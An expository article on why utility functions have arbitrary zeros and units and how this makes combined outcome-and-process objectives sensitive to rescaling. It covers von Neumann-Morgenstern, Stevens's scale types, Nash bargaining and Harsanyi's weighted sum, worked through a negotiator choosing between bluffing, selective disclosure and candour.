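# Scale invariance of utility functions and how objectives combine outcome and process

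## Outcome, manner and the numbers that score them

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each result an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for results the agent prefers. An agent is anything that weighs options and acts on them, usually a person. The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions, so doubling every utility or adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the agent's choices.

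Changing the zero or unit of a utility function doesn't affect an agent's choices while that single function scores everything the agent cares about. But many objectives combine a score for the outcome of an action with a score for the manner in which the agent acts. A negotiator, for example, may want to get good terms for a client and to deal honestly in getting them. Each score has its own zero and unit, and once a formula combines the two scores, the agent's choice can depend on those conventions.

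### Utilities and lotteries

If an agent only ranks its options, any numbers that rise with the ranking represent it, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 900. Decision theorists call this an ordinal utility function. Ordinal utilities are enough for choosing among certain outcomes but not among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two gambles, each with even odds between two prizes. The prizes have ordinal utilities of 2 and 4 in the first gamble, and 0 and 5 in the second. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 preserves the ranking of the four prizes but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble now looks better even though the agent's preferences haven't changed.

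In the vocabulary of the field, a gamble of this sort (a set of prizes with a known probability for each) is a lottery. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the prizes, p₁ to pₙ their probabilities, and u the agent's utility function. Under the orthodox theory, an agent should prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. This makes sense only if the utilities represent how far apart the prizes are as well as their order.

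Lotteries are also the way to get that information. Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She can have Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we vary the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when Cardiff's chance is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4, and if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok must be 4. Both sets of numbers describe the same traveller, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, multiplying the first set by 4 and adding 1 gives the second.

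Replacing a utility function u with a·u + b, where a is positive, is called a positive affine transformation. The number a changes the unit and b moves the zero. If an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy a short list of axioms, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that these are the only changes that leave the expected-utility description of the agent intact. So no option has an absolute utility. The utility of Bangkok, for example, is undefined until someone has picked numbers for two other places.

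Rescaling or shifting a utility function preserves the ratios between differences in utility. LessWrong's *utility function*, a reference entry on an online forum about rationality, gives the example of an agent for whom the step from vanilla to chocolate ice cream is 60% of the size of the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Utilities of 0, 5 and 8 for no ice cream, vanilla and chocolate fit that description, and so do 5, 10 and 13. According to the entry, the agent wants chocolate ice cream, not utility, which only measures how strongly the agent pursues the ice cream compared with other things.

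### Hardness, temperature and length

Like utility, some other quantities have a zero and unit that people have to make up. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) gave the general vocabulary for such cases. He was responding to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, without even agreeing on what "measurement" meant. Stevens sorted scales by how their values can be transformed while the scale still serves its purpose.

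The hardness of minerals is his standard example of an ordinal scale. The numbers give an order, and any other numbers in the same order would work just as well.

Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is on an interval scale, where the zero and the unit are both arbitrary. The permitted changes of scale are the positive affine transformations, such as multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32 to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. Although 40 is twice 20, 104 is not twice 68, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on these scales. The conversion does preserve ratios of differences. In Celsius, the gap from 20 to 40 is double the gap from 10 to 20, and the corresponding Fahrenheit gaps, 36 and 18, have the same ratio.

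Length is on a ratio scale. Its zero means no length at all and only its unit is arbitrary, so a table that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet. Utility measured by the lottery method is on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so its zero is arbitrary as well as its unit.

Stevens also told researchers which statistics they could properly compute on each kind of scale, and that part of his scheme has drawn criticism ever since. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that people who relied on the typology, by then including designers of statistical software, had never dealt with the classic objections to it and were ignoring decades of work on data analysis. That dispute is about how to analyse data. For an objective that an agent is supposed to act on, a narrower test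 is enough, namely whether a permitted change in the numbers changes what the agent does.

### The "what" and the "how"

The outcome term of an objective scores what results from an action, and the process term scores the manner in which the agent acts. Economists make a similar distinction. In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) argued that people value the conditions and processes that lead to a result as well as the result itself. Their examples, such as faculty members who resent a decision they agree with because nobody consulted them, mostly concern how institutions treat people. A process term here concerns the agent's own conduct, but the distinction between outcome and process is the same.

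One objection is that manner is itself part of the outcome. If the negotiator cares about having been honest, a single utility function can treat "good terms, honestly obtained" and "good terms, obtained by a bluff" as different outcomes and rank them both. Frey and colleagues addressed this objection in economics. They agreed that procedures can count as outcomes if an outcome is whatever people value, but they kept the distinction because economists' actual models define outcomes far more narrowly, often in money.

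For objectives, there is a more specific reason to keep the distinction between result and manner. A single utility function over complete packages of result and manner has one zero and one unit, and changing them leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. But someone has to assign a number to each package, usually by scoring the result and the manner separately and then combining the scores. This method involves two zeros and two units, whatever the parts are called.

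The most familiar way to combine scores is to add them up. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone choosing a flat. A small central flat at £800 a month gets +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for cost, a total of −2. A larger suburban flat at £600 gets −2, +3 and −1, a total of 0, so it ranks higher. If she also lists "short commute" and "can get up later" as separate advantages of the central flat, and the opposite as drawbacks of the suburban one, the totals become 0 and −2. The central flat now ranks higher, but only because she has counted its location three times. It is easy to make the same mistake with outcome and process. Honest dealing may bring a negotiator repeat business, and if the outcome term already includes that business, including it in the process term counts it twice.

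An additive combination has the form outcome term plus weight times process term. The weight, called the trade-off weight, is how much of the outcome term makes up for losing one unit of the process term. A multiplicative combination has the form outcome term times process term. In an exercise from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person cares only about wealth and height, and her utility is her wealth in pounds times her height in metres. Pounds and metres both have a meaningful zero. It is much less clear whether zero honesty would be silence, a lie in every sentence or something else.

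Grietzer (2026) proposes a two-part objective of this kind in *After Orthogonality*, an essay on virtue ethics and AI. Each action gets a score for its "x-ness", meaning how far it shows some quality x, such as kindness or honesty. The agent then chooses by the sum of two utility functions, one of the current action's x-ness and one of the total x-ness it expects of its own future actions. Both functions are bounded, with a tighter bound on the one for future actions. The outcome term and the process term therefore score the same quality at different times.

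### A negotiator with three options

An example with fixed numbers illustrates the difficulty. An agent negotiating a contract for a client can bluff (A), disclose selectively (B), or be fully candid (C). Selective disclosure means saying nothing false but withholding whatever would weaken the client's position.

| Option | Outcome score | Process score | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bluff | 12 | 2 | 14 | 24 |
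| B: disclose selectively | 7 | 6 | 13 | 42 |
| C: full candour | 4 | 8 | 12 | 32 |

The outcome scores are expected utilities. For example, bluffing is equally likely to lead to excellent terms, with a utility of 20, or poor terms, with a utility of 4, so its expected utility is 12. The process scores rate how honestly the agent behaves. The agent would bluff if it considered only the outcome scores and be candid if it considered only the process scores.

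The agent bluffs under the plain sum (a trade-off weight of 1) and discloses selectively under the plain product. This difference is acceptable in itself, since a sum and a product strike a balance in different ways and we would expect them to disagree sometimes. The problem arises when someone rescales the outcome scores, which an interval scale permits.

Whoever scored the deals could sensibly have used a different scale. They could have halved every number, just as one might quote a temperature in larger degrees. They could also have set the zero 10 points lower, at some disaster for the client that none of the options risks, or 6 points higher, at the value of an offer the client already holds, so that anything worse would get a negative score.

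| Outcome scores | A, B, C | Sums | Choice by sum | Products | Choice by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 7, 4 | 14, 13, 12 | A | 24, 42, 32 | B |
| Halved | 6, 3.5, 2 | 8, 9.5, 10 | C | 12, 21, 16 | B |
| Plus 10 | 22, 17, 14 | 24, 23, 22 | A | 44, 102, 112 | C |
| Minus 6 | 6, 1, −2 | 8, 7, 6 | A | 12, 6, −16 | A |

Halving the outcome scores moves the top rank under the sum from bluffing all the way to full candour, but doesn't change which option ranks first under the product. Shifting the zero doesn't change the ranking under the sum, but under the product it puts full candour first if the shift is in one direction and bluffing first if it is in the other. These three changes look harmless, but each one puts a different option first under the product.

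In every row of the table, B's outcome score lies three eighths of the way up from C's to A's. An agent that cared only about outcomes would always be indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 3/8 chance of A's result and a 5/8 chance of C's. It would also always pick A from the three options. The combined choice changes even though the outcome scores describe the same preferences throughout and the process scores stay the same.

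Changing the honesty scale can also change the agent's choice. Doubling the scale's length makes the process scores 4, 12 and 16. Adding the original outcome scores gives 16, 19 and 20, so the agent chooses full candour. If the honesty scale instead starts 10 points higher, the process scores are 12, 16 and 18. Multiplying them by the outcome scores gives 144, 112 and 72, so the agent bluffs. But rescaling the final total doesn't change the ranking. Doubling the original sums and adding 5 gives 33, 31 and 29, with A still first.

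All this relies on the strong assumption that the process scores form an interval scale. Stevens listed scales of personality traits as ordinal, and a rating of honesty may well be ordinal too. If so, process scores of 2, 7.5 and 8 would be as valid as 2, 6 and 8. The sums would then be 14, 14.5 and 12, and the agent would disclose selectively, the one option that had not yet had the highest sum.

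A similar problem arises in decision theory when comparing utilities between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that even if two travellers rank Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff alike and accept the same gambles among them, sending the first to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok may not yield the same total utility as the reverse. One may love Cardiff while the other finds it only the least bad option. The negotiating agent has two such scales in a single objective, and it has to act on the combined figure. If the zero and unit of each score are arbitrary, it is unclear what determines the agent's choice.

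## 1944 to 1954: why utility has no natural zero or unit

The negotiator's outcome scores are arbitrary because of how decision theorists derive utilities. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their theory required players to have numerical utilities, but many economists at the time thought utility could only be a ranking. In the second edition, in 1947, they added a proof that an agent has a numerical utility function whenever its preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions. The proof builds the function from the agent's choices, but someone has to pick two numbers that the choices don't determine.

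### The four axioms

Textbooks now usually state the conditions as four axioms. In the table below, L, M and N are lotteries, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. L ≽ M means the agent likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M means it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M means it is indifferent between them. The mixture pL + (1 − p)M gives L with probability p and M otherwise.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
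|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | Its preferences don't run in circles |
| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then M ~ pL + (1 − p)N for some p | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between |
| Independence | For p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N | Mixing the same third lottery into both sides doesn't change the preference |

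If a lottery's prizes are themselves lotteries, only the overall probability of each final prize matters. For example, a 50% chance of a 50% chance of winning a prize counts the same as a 25% chance of winning it.

### Building the function

Suppose selective disclosure is certain to get the negotiator's client middling terms, and full candour is certain to get poor terms. Bluffing, as before, gets excellent or poor terms with even odds. By completeness and transitivity, the agent can rank the three possible results, with excellent terms first and poor terms last. We set the utility of poor terms at 0 and of excellent terms at 1, though any two numbers would do as long as the second is higher.

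Continuity gives the numbers in between. For any result o there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between o and a lottery with a chance p of the best result and 1 − p of the worst:

o ~ p·best + (1 − p)·worst

The utility u(o) is this p. If the agent is indifferent between middling terms and a gamble with a 3/16 chance of excellent terms and a 13/16 chance of poor ones, middling terms have a utility of 3/16.

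This definition works only if a single p fits each result, and independence guarantees that. For example, one lottery might give the best result with a 60% chance and another with a 50% chance, with both otherwise giving the worst. We can line them up so that both give the best result in the same 50 chances out of 100 and the worst in the same 40. In the other 10, the first lottery gives the best result and the second gives the worst. By independence the 90 shared chances don't matter, so the agent prefers the first lottery. The same argument works for any two different probabilities, so the agent can't be indifferent between o and each of two such lotteries with different values of p.

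Independence also lets us extend the function to lotteries. Suppose a tactic leads to excellent terms or middling terms with even odds. The agent is indifferent between middling terms and the 3/16 lottery, so we can swap one for the other inside the gamble without making it better or worse. The tactic is then equivalent to a lottery between excellent and poor terms, with a 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/16, or 19/32, chance of excellent terms. This is also the tactic's expected utility, 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3/16. Any lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best result, equal to its expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

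The two reference points don't have to be the best and worst outcomes. If o is better than the upper reference point, we look for the p at which the agent is indifferent between that point and a lottery with a chance p of o and 1 − p of the lower reference point. This gives 1 = p·u(o), so u(o) = 1/p. If o is worse than the lower reference point, we look for a lottery between o and the upper point that is as good as the lower one. Suppose the agent is indifferent between poor terms and a lottery with a 7/15 chance of excellent terms and an 8/15 chance of a disaster for the client. Then 0 = 7/15 + 8/15·u(disaster), so the disaster has a utility of −7/8. This is negative only because the disaster is worse than poor terms, which we arbitrarily put at 0.

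### Why only the zero and unit can change

Suppose someone else has a function v whose expected values also represent the agent's preferences. The agent is indifferent between o and its best-or-worst lottery, so v must give them equal expected values:

v(o) = p·v(best) + (1 − p)·v(worst) = v(worst) + p·(v(best) − v(worst))

Since p is u(o), v = a·u + b, where a is v(best) − v(worst) and b is v(worst). Here a is positive because the agent prefers the best result to the worst. Choosing the two end values determines every value in between. In the negotiator's original scores, the end values were 20 and 4, so v = 16u + 4, and middling terms, which have a u of 3/16, have a v of 7.

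Every positive affine transformation of u keeps lotteries in the same order. Replacing u with a·u + b, where a is positive, changes each lottery's expected utility from EU to a·EU + b, because its probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying two expected utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to both doesn't change which is larger.

Other increasing transformations preserve the order of the results but not the order of the lotteries. Suppose three results have utilities 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent is indifferent between the middle result and an even lottery between the other two. Squaring the utilities gives 0, 0.25 and 1, which keeps the ranking. But the even lottery then has an expected utility of 0.5, against 0.25 for the middle result, so an agent with the squared utilities would strictly prefer the lottery.

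Stevens used the same operation to test a scale's type. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values, it isn't even an interval scale, and if it still serves its purpose after someone adds a constant, it isn't a ratio scale. Utility still serves its purpose with a constant added but not when squared, so it is on an interval scale. According to *Basic Measurement Theory*, a chapter on the mathematics of measurement, a scale's type must be proved and doesn't depend on the experimenter's whims.

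### What one can truthfully say about utilities

Measurement theorists call a statement about utilities meaningful if no permitted change of scale affects whether it is true. We can test whether a statement is meaningful with three equally good sets of numbers for the client's terms.

| Terms | Original scores | Worst at 0, best at 1 | Original minus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 20 | 1 | 10 |
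| Middling | 7 | 3/16 | −3 |
| Poor | 4 | 0 | −6 |

In all three columns, the step from middling to excellent terms is 13/3 times the step from poor to middling. This ratio is a fact about the agent, because it follows from the odds at which the agent is indifferent. "Excellent terms are five times as good as poor terms" is true only in the first column, and "middling terms are below zero" is true only in the last, so neither statement describes the agent.

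Comparisons of expected utility are also meaningful. Bluffing has a higher expected utility than selective disclosure in all three sets of numbers: 12 against 7 in the original, 1/2 against 3/16 in the second and 2 against −3 in the third. But the claim that bluffing is better by 5 points depends on the choice of unit, and the claim that it is 70% better depends on the choice of zero.

A rule such as "never accept a negative score" therefore has no basis in the agent's preferences unless someone sets zero at a particular result. If zero is the offer the client already holds, the rule becomes "never accept less than the current offer", and the agent could apply it without referring to utilities.

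### The missing axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book doesn't list independence among its axioms, and Fishburn and Wakker explain why in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's "utilities" correspond to classes of lotteries, each containing all the lotteries that the agent finds equally good. They assumed that two classes can be mixed just as two lotteries can. But the result is well defined only if it doesn't depend on which lottery is picked from each class. Their assumption therefore requires independence for indifferent lotteries, meaning that if P and P′ are in the same class, pP + (1 − p)Q is exactly as good as pP′ + (1 − p)Q.

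Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the step to the treatment of physical quantities such as mass. If we swap one object on a scale for another of equal mass, the total stays the same, which is why adding masses makes sense. Physicists know this from experience, but Fishburn and Wakker point out that the matching condition for lotteries has no such empirical support.

Norman Dalkey, who took part in discussions of the subject at the RAND Corporation, spotted the hidden assumption of independence in 1949, but few people noticed, and the confusion lasted until Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952. In 1950, Jacob Marschak and John Nash had each stated independence as an explicit condition in the same issue of *Econometrica*. In letters that year, the economist Paul Samuelson convinced the statistician Leonard Savage that expected utility needed the full independence condition, and Savage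 convinced Samuelson that a rational agent should satisfy it.

Samuelson's own reason for independence, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had hinted at, was that the prizes of a lottery are mutually exclusive. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but lottery prizes can't complement each other in this way because the agent gets only one of them. This argument doesn't apply to the outcome and manner of a single action, because they occur together. For example, good terms might be worth more to the negotiator if it got them honestly.

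Independence is also the axiom that people most famously break, in a case the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a guaranteed million to a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function fits both preferences, because the first requires 0.11·u(1m) to be greater than 0.10·u(5m) + 0.01·u(0) and the second requires it to be smaller.

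This is a serious problem for expected utility as a description of people. It matters less for an objective that someone designs, because the designer can decide that the agent should satisfy independence. Utility may also have an interval scale even without the independence axiom. Narens and Luce (1986) showed that, under conditions on how many transformations a scale permits, measurement on the real numbers allows only ratio scales, interval scales and a type in between. Their interval case leads to a generalisation of expected utility that accommodates some of the observed violations.

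### Do the numbers measure strength of preference?

Ratios of utility differences are meaningful, so it is natural to read them as strengths of preference, but economists have argued over whether the lottery method justifies this. On this reading, the negotiator wants the step from middling to excellent terms more than four times as much as the step from poor to middling.

A woman is indifferent between £30 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and of £100 at 1, £30 has a utility of 1/2 for her. She may be indifferent because the first £30 matters as much to her as the next £70, or because every pound matters equally to her and she dislikes risk. Her choice is the same in either case, and so is the utility function we build from it.

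The first interpretation goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that the value of a little extra wealth is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. Someone who values money this way will turn down some gambles that are favourable on average, even without a separate dislike of risk. This explanation is simple because it uses one set of numbers to account for both how much people value money and how they gamble with it.

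Strict ordinalists rejected measurable utility altogether. The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* presents their argument that an actual choice shows only that a person prefers one thing to another, and that psychological magnitudes cannot be measured because they have no objective unit that one could lay end to end. This second claim defines measurement too narrowly. Stevens argued that much measurement does not involve laying units end to end. For example, we mark off equal intervals of temperature by equal expansions of a fluid. The lottery method similarly marks off equal intervals of utility by equal changes in probability.

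The first part is harder to answer. Choices among lotteries do reveal the 3/16 for middling terms, but that number is a utility only because we've decided to represent the agent by averages. We could instead square each lottery's expected utility on the 0-to-1 scale. In the example with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, the middle result and the even lottery would both come out at 0.25, and every other comparison between lotteries would stay the same. This representation fits the preferences equally well. We use plain expected utility because averages are convenient. Von Neumann and Morgenstern openly acknowledged this, writing that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as the thing whose averages one may legitimately take.

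Herstein and John Milnor made the result more abstract in *An Axiomatic Approach to Measurable Utility* (1953). They replaced lotteries with a mixture set, which is any collection of things that can be mixed in proportions between 0 and 1, subject to a few rules. For example, mixing x and y with all the weight on x gives x, and 30% of x with 70% of y is the same as 70% of y with 30% of x. They allowed infinitely many certain outcomes and needed independence only for half-and-half mixtures. Denti (2015) explains in *Expected Utility*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that Herstein and Milnor aimed to prove the theorem without assuming any notion of closeness between lotteries. Mongin (1996) suggested in *A Note on Mixture Sets in Decision Theory* that decision theorists might not need mixture sets, since they could use the more familiar convex sets. O'Callaghan (2018), in *Axioms for measuring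 utility on partial mixture sets*, covered cases where some mixtures are missing, using stronger axioms.

Herstein and Milnor call a utility function "measurable" if the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts. Their axioms don't refer to satisfaction or intensity of desire, which supports the view that the theorem alone isn't enough to establish whether utilities measure strength of preference.

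In a 1954 article on "measurable utility", Daniel Ellsberg distinguished the two notions of utility by how each was measured. Older economists had relied on introspection about how much more satisfaction one thing gives than another, while the new method relied on choices among gambles. Both procedures could yield interval scales, but the scales could still disagree, much as two thermometers with different fluids can agree at freezing and boiling but differ slightly in between.

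Experiments from the same period don't show which of the two readings is correct. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee in 1948 and 1949, and Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel in 1954, measured people's utilities for money through gambles, and both teams concluded that utility was measurable. But the woman with the £30 would make the same choices in these experiments whichever story about her is true.

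Wakker (1984) later made the strength reading more precise. *Cardinal Coordinate Independence* gave a condition on preferences among uncertain prospects that guarantees a strength-of-preference ordering for money that holds in every state of the world. An ordinalist can reply that this ordering still comes from choices under uncertainty. Fishburn and Wakker deliberately left the dispute aside in their history of independence.

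Whether or not utilities measure strength of preference, they don't determine how to weigh outcome against process in a combined objective. Even if they do measure it, they only allow us to compare steps on the same scale, not a step in the client's terms with a step in honesty.

### One joint function or two separate ones

The theorem doesn't restrict what can count as a prize, so a prize can combine a result with the way it was obtained, such as "excellent terms, obtained by a bluff". To build a utility function over these combinations, we assign 0 to the worst (say, poor terms obtained by a bluff) and 1 to the best (excellent terms obtained with full candour). We then find the agent's indifference probability for each of the others.

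Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 0.6 to excellent terms reached by a bluff, 0.5 to middling terms reached by selective disclosure and 0.35 to poor terms reached with full candour. Bluffing gives an even chance of a package worth 0.6 or one worth 0, so its expected utility is 0.3. Selective disclosure has the highest expected utility, so the agent chooses it. Rescaling the utilities can't change this choice, because a single function scores everything the agent cares about.

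Another agent might assign 0.9 to excellent terms won by bluffing and 0.4 to middling terms won by selective disclosure. Bluffing would then be worth 0.45 and would rank first. This agent has different preferences because it is more willing to give up honesty for a chance of good terms, so no change of zero or unit can turn one agent's utilities into the other's.

The packages can include almost any feature of how the agent acts, but von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged one exception. Because only final chances count, the agent can't care about the gambling itself, for instance by enjoying a two-stage draw more than a single draw with the same odds. They thought a separate utility of gambling would lead to contradictions within their system. Anyone who wants to count the gambling itself has to include it in the description of the prizes or give up an axiom.

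Scoring the terms and the manner with separate functions, u and w, leaves more numbers arbitrary. Even if we grant that lotteries can put manner on an interval scale too, each function has its own zero and unit, so a·u + b and c·w + d describe the same two sets of preferences for any b and d and any positive a and c. That makes four arbitrary numbers, whereas the joint function has only two, neither of which affects the choice. With separate functions, halving or shifting the negotiator's outcome scores could therefore change its choice.

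The joint function needs no additional trade-off weight because some of the questions we ask to build it require the agent to weigh better terms against more honest dealing. With ten possible results and ten manners of acting, there are a hundred packages. After we fix the utilities of the best and the worst, the joint function takes 98 indifference probabilities. The separate functions take only eight each, but none of those 16 questions involves that trade-off. Eliciting 98 answers is laborious, so it is useful to know when a joint function splits into a sum or a product of simpler ones.

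## 1950 to 1976: when utilities may be added and when multiplied

Between 1950 and 1976, economists and decision analysts worked out the conditions under which a sum or product of separate utilities can represent an agent's preferences. The earliest results concerned two or more people, each with a utility function. The mathematics also applies to a single agent with an outcome score and a process score, because the zeros and units of those scores are also arbitrary.

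### Nash's product

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two parties, such as an employer and a labour union, who can both gain by cooperating but want different agreements. He wanted a rule that picks one agreement using only their utilities. The available agreements include lotteries between agreements, so on a graph of the two utilities, every point on the straight line between two available points is also available.

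Nash singled out the result of not cooperating at all and set both people's utilities at zero there, which left only the units arbitrary. Economists now call this result the disagreement point, and write its utilities as d₁ and d₂ when they aren't zero. Nash then imposed three conditions on the rule:

1. No available agreement is better for both people than the chosen one.
2. If some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one doesn't, it remains the choice.
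3. If the graph looks the same when the two people swap places, they get equal utilities.

Economists call the second condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It differs from the independence axiom for lotteries, which Nash assumed separately for each person's preferences.

Only one rule satisfies all three conditions. Among the agreements that leave neither person worse off than at the disagreement point, it picks the one with the largest value of

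(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash's proof relies on the freedom to choose units so that the disagreement point is at (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is at (1, 1). No available point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the straight line from (1, 1) to that point would also be available, and points on it near (1, 1) would have products above the maximum of 1. So all the available points fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If everything in the square were available, the first and third conditions would leave only (1, 1). By the second condition, (1, 1) is still the choice when we remove the points that aren't available.

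Neither arbitrary number affects which outcome the rule selects. Replacing u₁ with a·u₁ + b also turns d₁ into a·d₁ + b, so the first person's gain becomes a·(u₁ − d₁). The b cancels, and the a scales every product equally.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter goods, and Nash remarked that their utility functions are arbitrary. Under his rule, Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, they would gain 14 and 4, a product of 56. The second trade has the higher sum, 18 against 17, but only in these units. If we triple Jack's utilities, the first trade has the higher sum, 27 against 26, and still has the higher product, 180 against 168.

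The negotiating agent's two scores can take the place of the two people. Suppose the disagreement point is (4, 2), the poor terms and low honesty score that follow a failed bluff. Bluffing (A) then gains 8 in outcome and 0 in process, selective disclosure (B) gains 3 and 4, and full candour (C) gains 0 and 6. The products are 0, 12 and 0, so B ranks first. Halving the outcome scores moves the disagreement point to (2, 2) and halves the products, so B still ranks first. Adding 10 to the original outcome scores moves the disagreement point to (14, 2) and leaves the products and the ranking unchanged.

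The agent can do better under Nash's rule by choosing its tactic at random. With an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of A, its expected scores are 8 and 5.2, so it gains 4 and 3.2. The product is 12.8, the highest of any available lottery. But ranking options by this product violates the independence axiom. B ranks above A, so replacing a 20% chance of B with a 20% chance of A should make the agent's prospects worse, yet the resulting lottery ranks above B. Similarly, A and C each have a product of 0, but an even lottery between them has a product of 12, the same as B.

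### A disagreement point for honesty

The outcome term has a natural disagreement point, which is what the client gets if the talks fail. Finding one for the process term is harder. An agent that walks away without speaking has told no lies, so its honesty score might be 8, the same as for full candour. No option would then score higher on honesty than the disagreement point, and Nash's rule applies only when both sides could gain.

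We could instead set the zero at the worst conduct among the options, which scores 2 in the example, but this zero depends on which options are available. If the agent could also forge a document, with an honesty score of −4, the products for A, B and C would become 48, 30 and 0. Adding this worse option would move bluffing to first place among the single options.

A minimum standard, such as a rule of professional conduct, doesn't have this problem. Suppose the standard sets the zero at 5, which puts bluffing below it. The best lottery is then a 75% chance of B and a 25% chance of C, whereas with the zero at 2 it mixed B with bluffing. Such a standard may well be the best available zero, but choosing it is a judgement about how honest the agent should be and no longer a convention of measurement.

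Even with a fixed disagreement point, rules other than the product are possible. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. Their rule gives both sides the same fraction of the largest gain each could have had. With the disagreement point at (4, 2), the largest gains are 8 and 6, and a lottery with about a 77% chance of B and a 23% chance of A gives each side about 52% of its largest gain. Changing a utility's zero or unit doesn't affect this rule either.

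### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Five years after Nash, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was concerned with how an observer should rank situations that affect many people. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states the result in a compact form. Suppose that the observer and all the individuals satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Economists call this second assumption Pareto indifference. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

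U = a₁·u₁ + a₂·u₂ + … + aₙ·uₙ + b

Let u be the negotiator's outcome score and v the process score. Pareto indifference now means that the negotiator is indifferent between two lotteries with the same expected outcome score and the same expected process score. The overall value of a lottery therefore depends only on those two numbers.

When we mix two lotteries, each expected score of the mixture is the average of the original scores, weighted by the odds. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms imply that the overall value is averaged in the same way. An even lottery between A and C, for example, has expected scores of 8 and 5 and a value halfway between the values of A and C. Any other option with scores of 8 and 5 must have that value too. This holds for every pair of lotteries and all odds, so the overall value changes at a constant rate along any straight line on the graph. It must therefore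 be a weighted sum of u and v, plus a constant.

The theorem shows that there are weights, but doesn't determine them, and they depend on the units. Suppose the agent maximises u + w·v, and someone rescales the two scores to a·u + b and c·v + d without changing w. The new sum is

(a·u + b) + w·(c·v + d) = a·(u + (w·c/a)·v) + b + w·d

The last two terms are the same for every option, so the scores' zero points don't affect the agent's choices. The units matter only because they change the effective weight from w to w·c/a. Whoever rescales the scores has to multiply w by a/c to keep the agent's choices the same.

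Halving the outcome scores had the same effect as doubling the weight on honesty from 1 to 2, which explains why the negotiator went from bluffing straight to full candour. It skipped selective disclosure because that option has the highest sum only for weights between 1.25 and 1.5. If the weight had also been halved, the sums would have been 7, 6.5 and 6, and the negotiator would still have bluffed.

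Pareto indifference allows negative weights, as Harsanyi noted in an endnote, so an agent that counted honesty as a drawback would still satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Mongin shows that all the weights are positive under a stronger assumption. For the negotiator, this assumption is that one lottery ranks above another if it is better on one term and at least as good on the other.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem depend on the utility functions one starts with. Classical utilitarianism gives everyone the same weight, but in the theorem the weights are derived from one given set of utility functions. If we double one person's utilities, we have to halve that person's weight to keep the same ranking. Mongin responded with a version of the theorem in which one rule, with fixed weights, covers every possible set of utility functions. This answers Sen's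 objection about the weights, but halving one person's utilities can now change the ranking, so we need to know how different people's units compare before we apply the rule.

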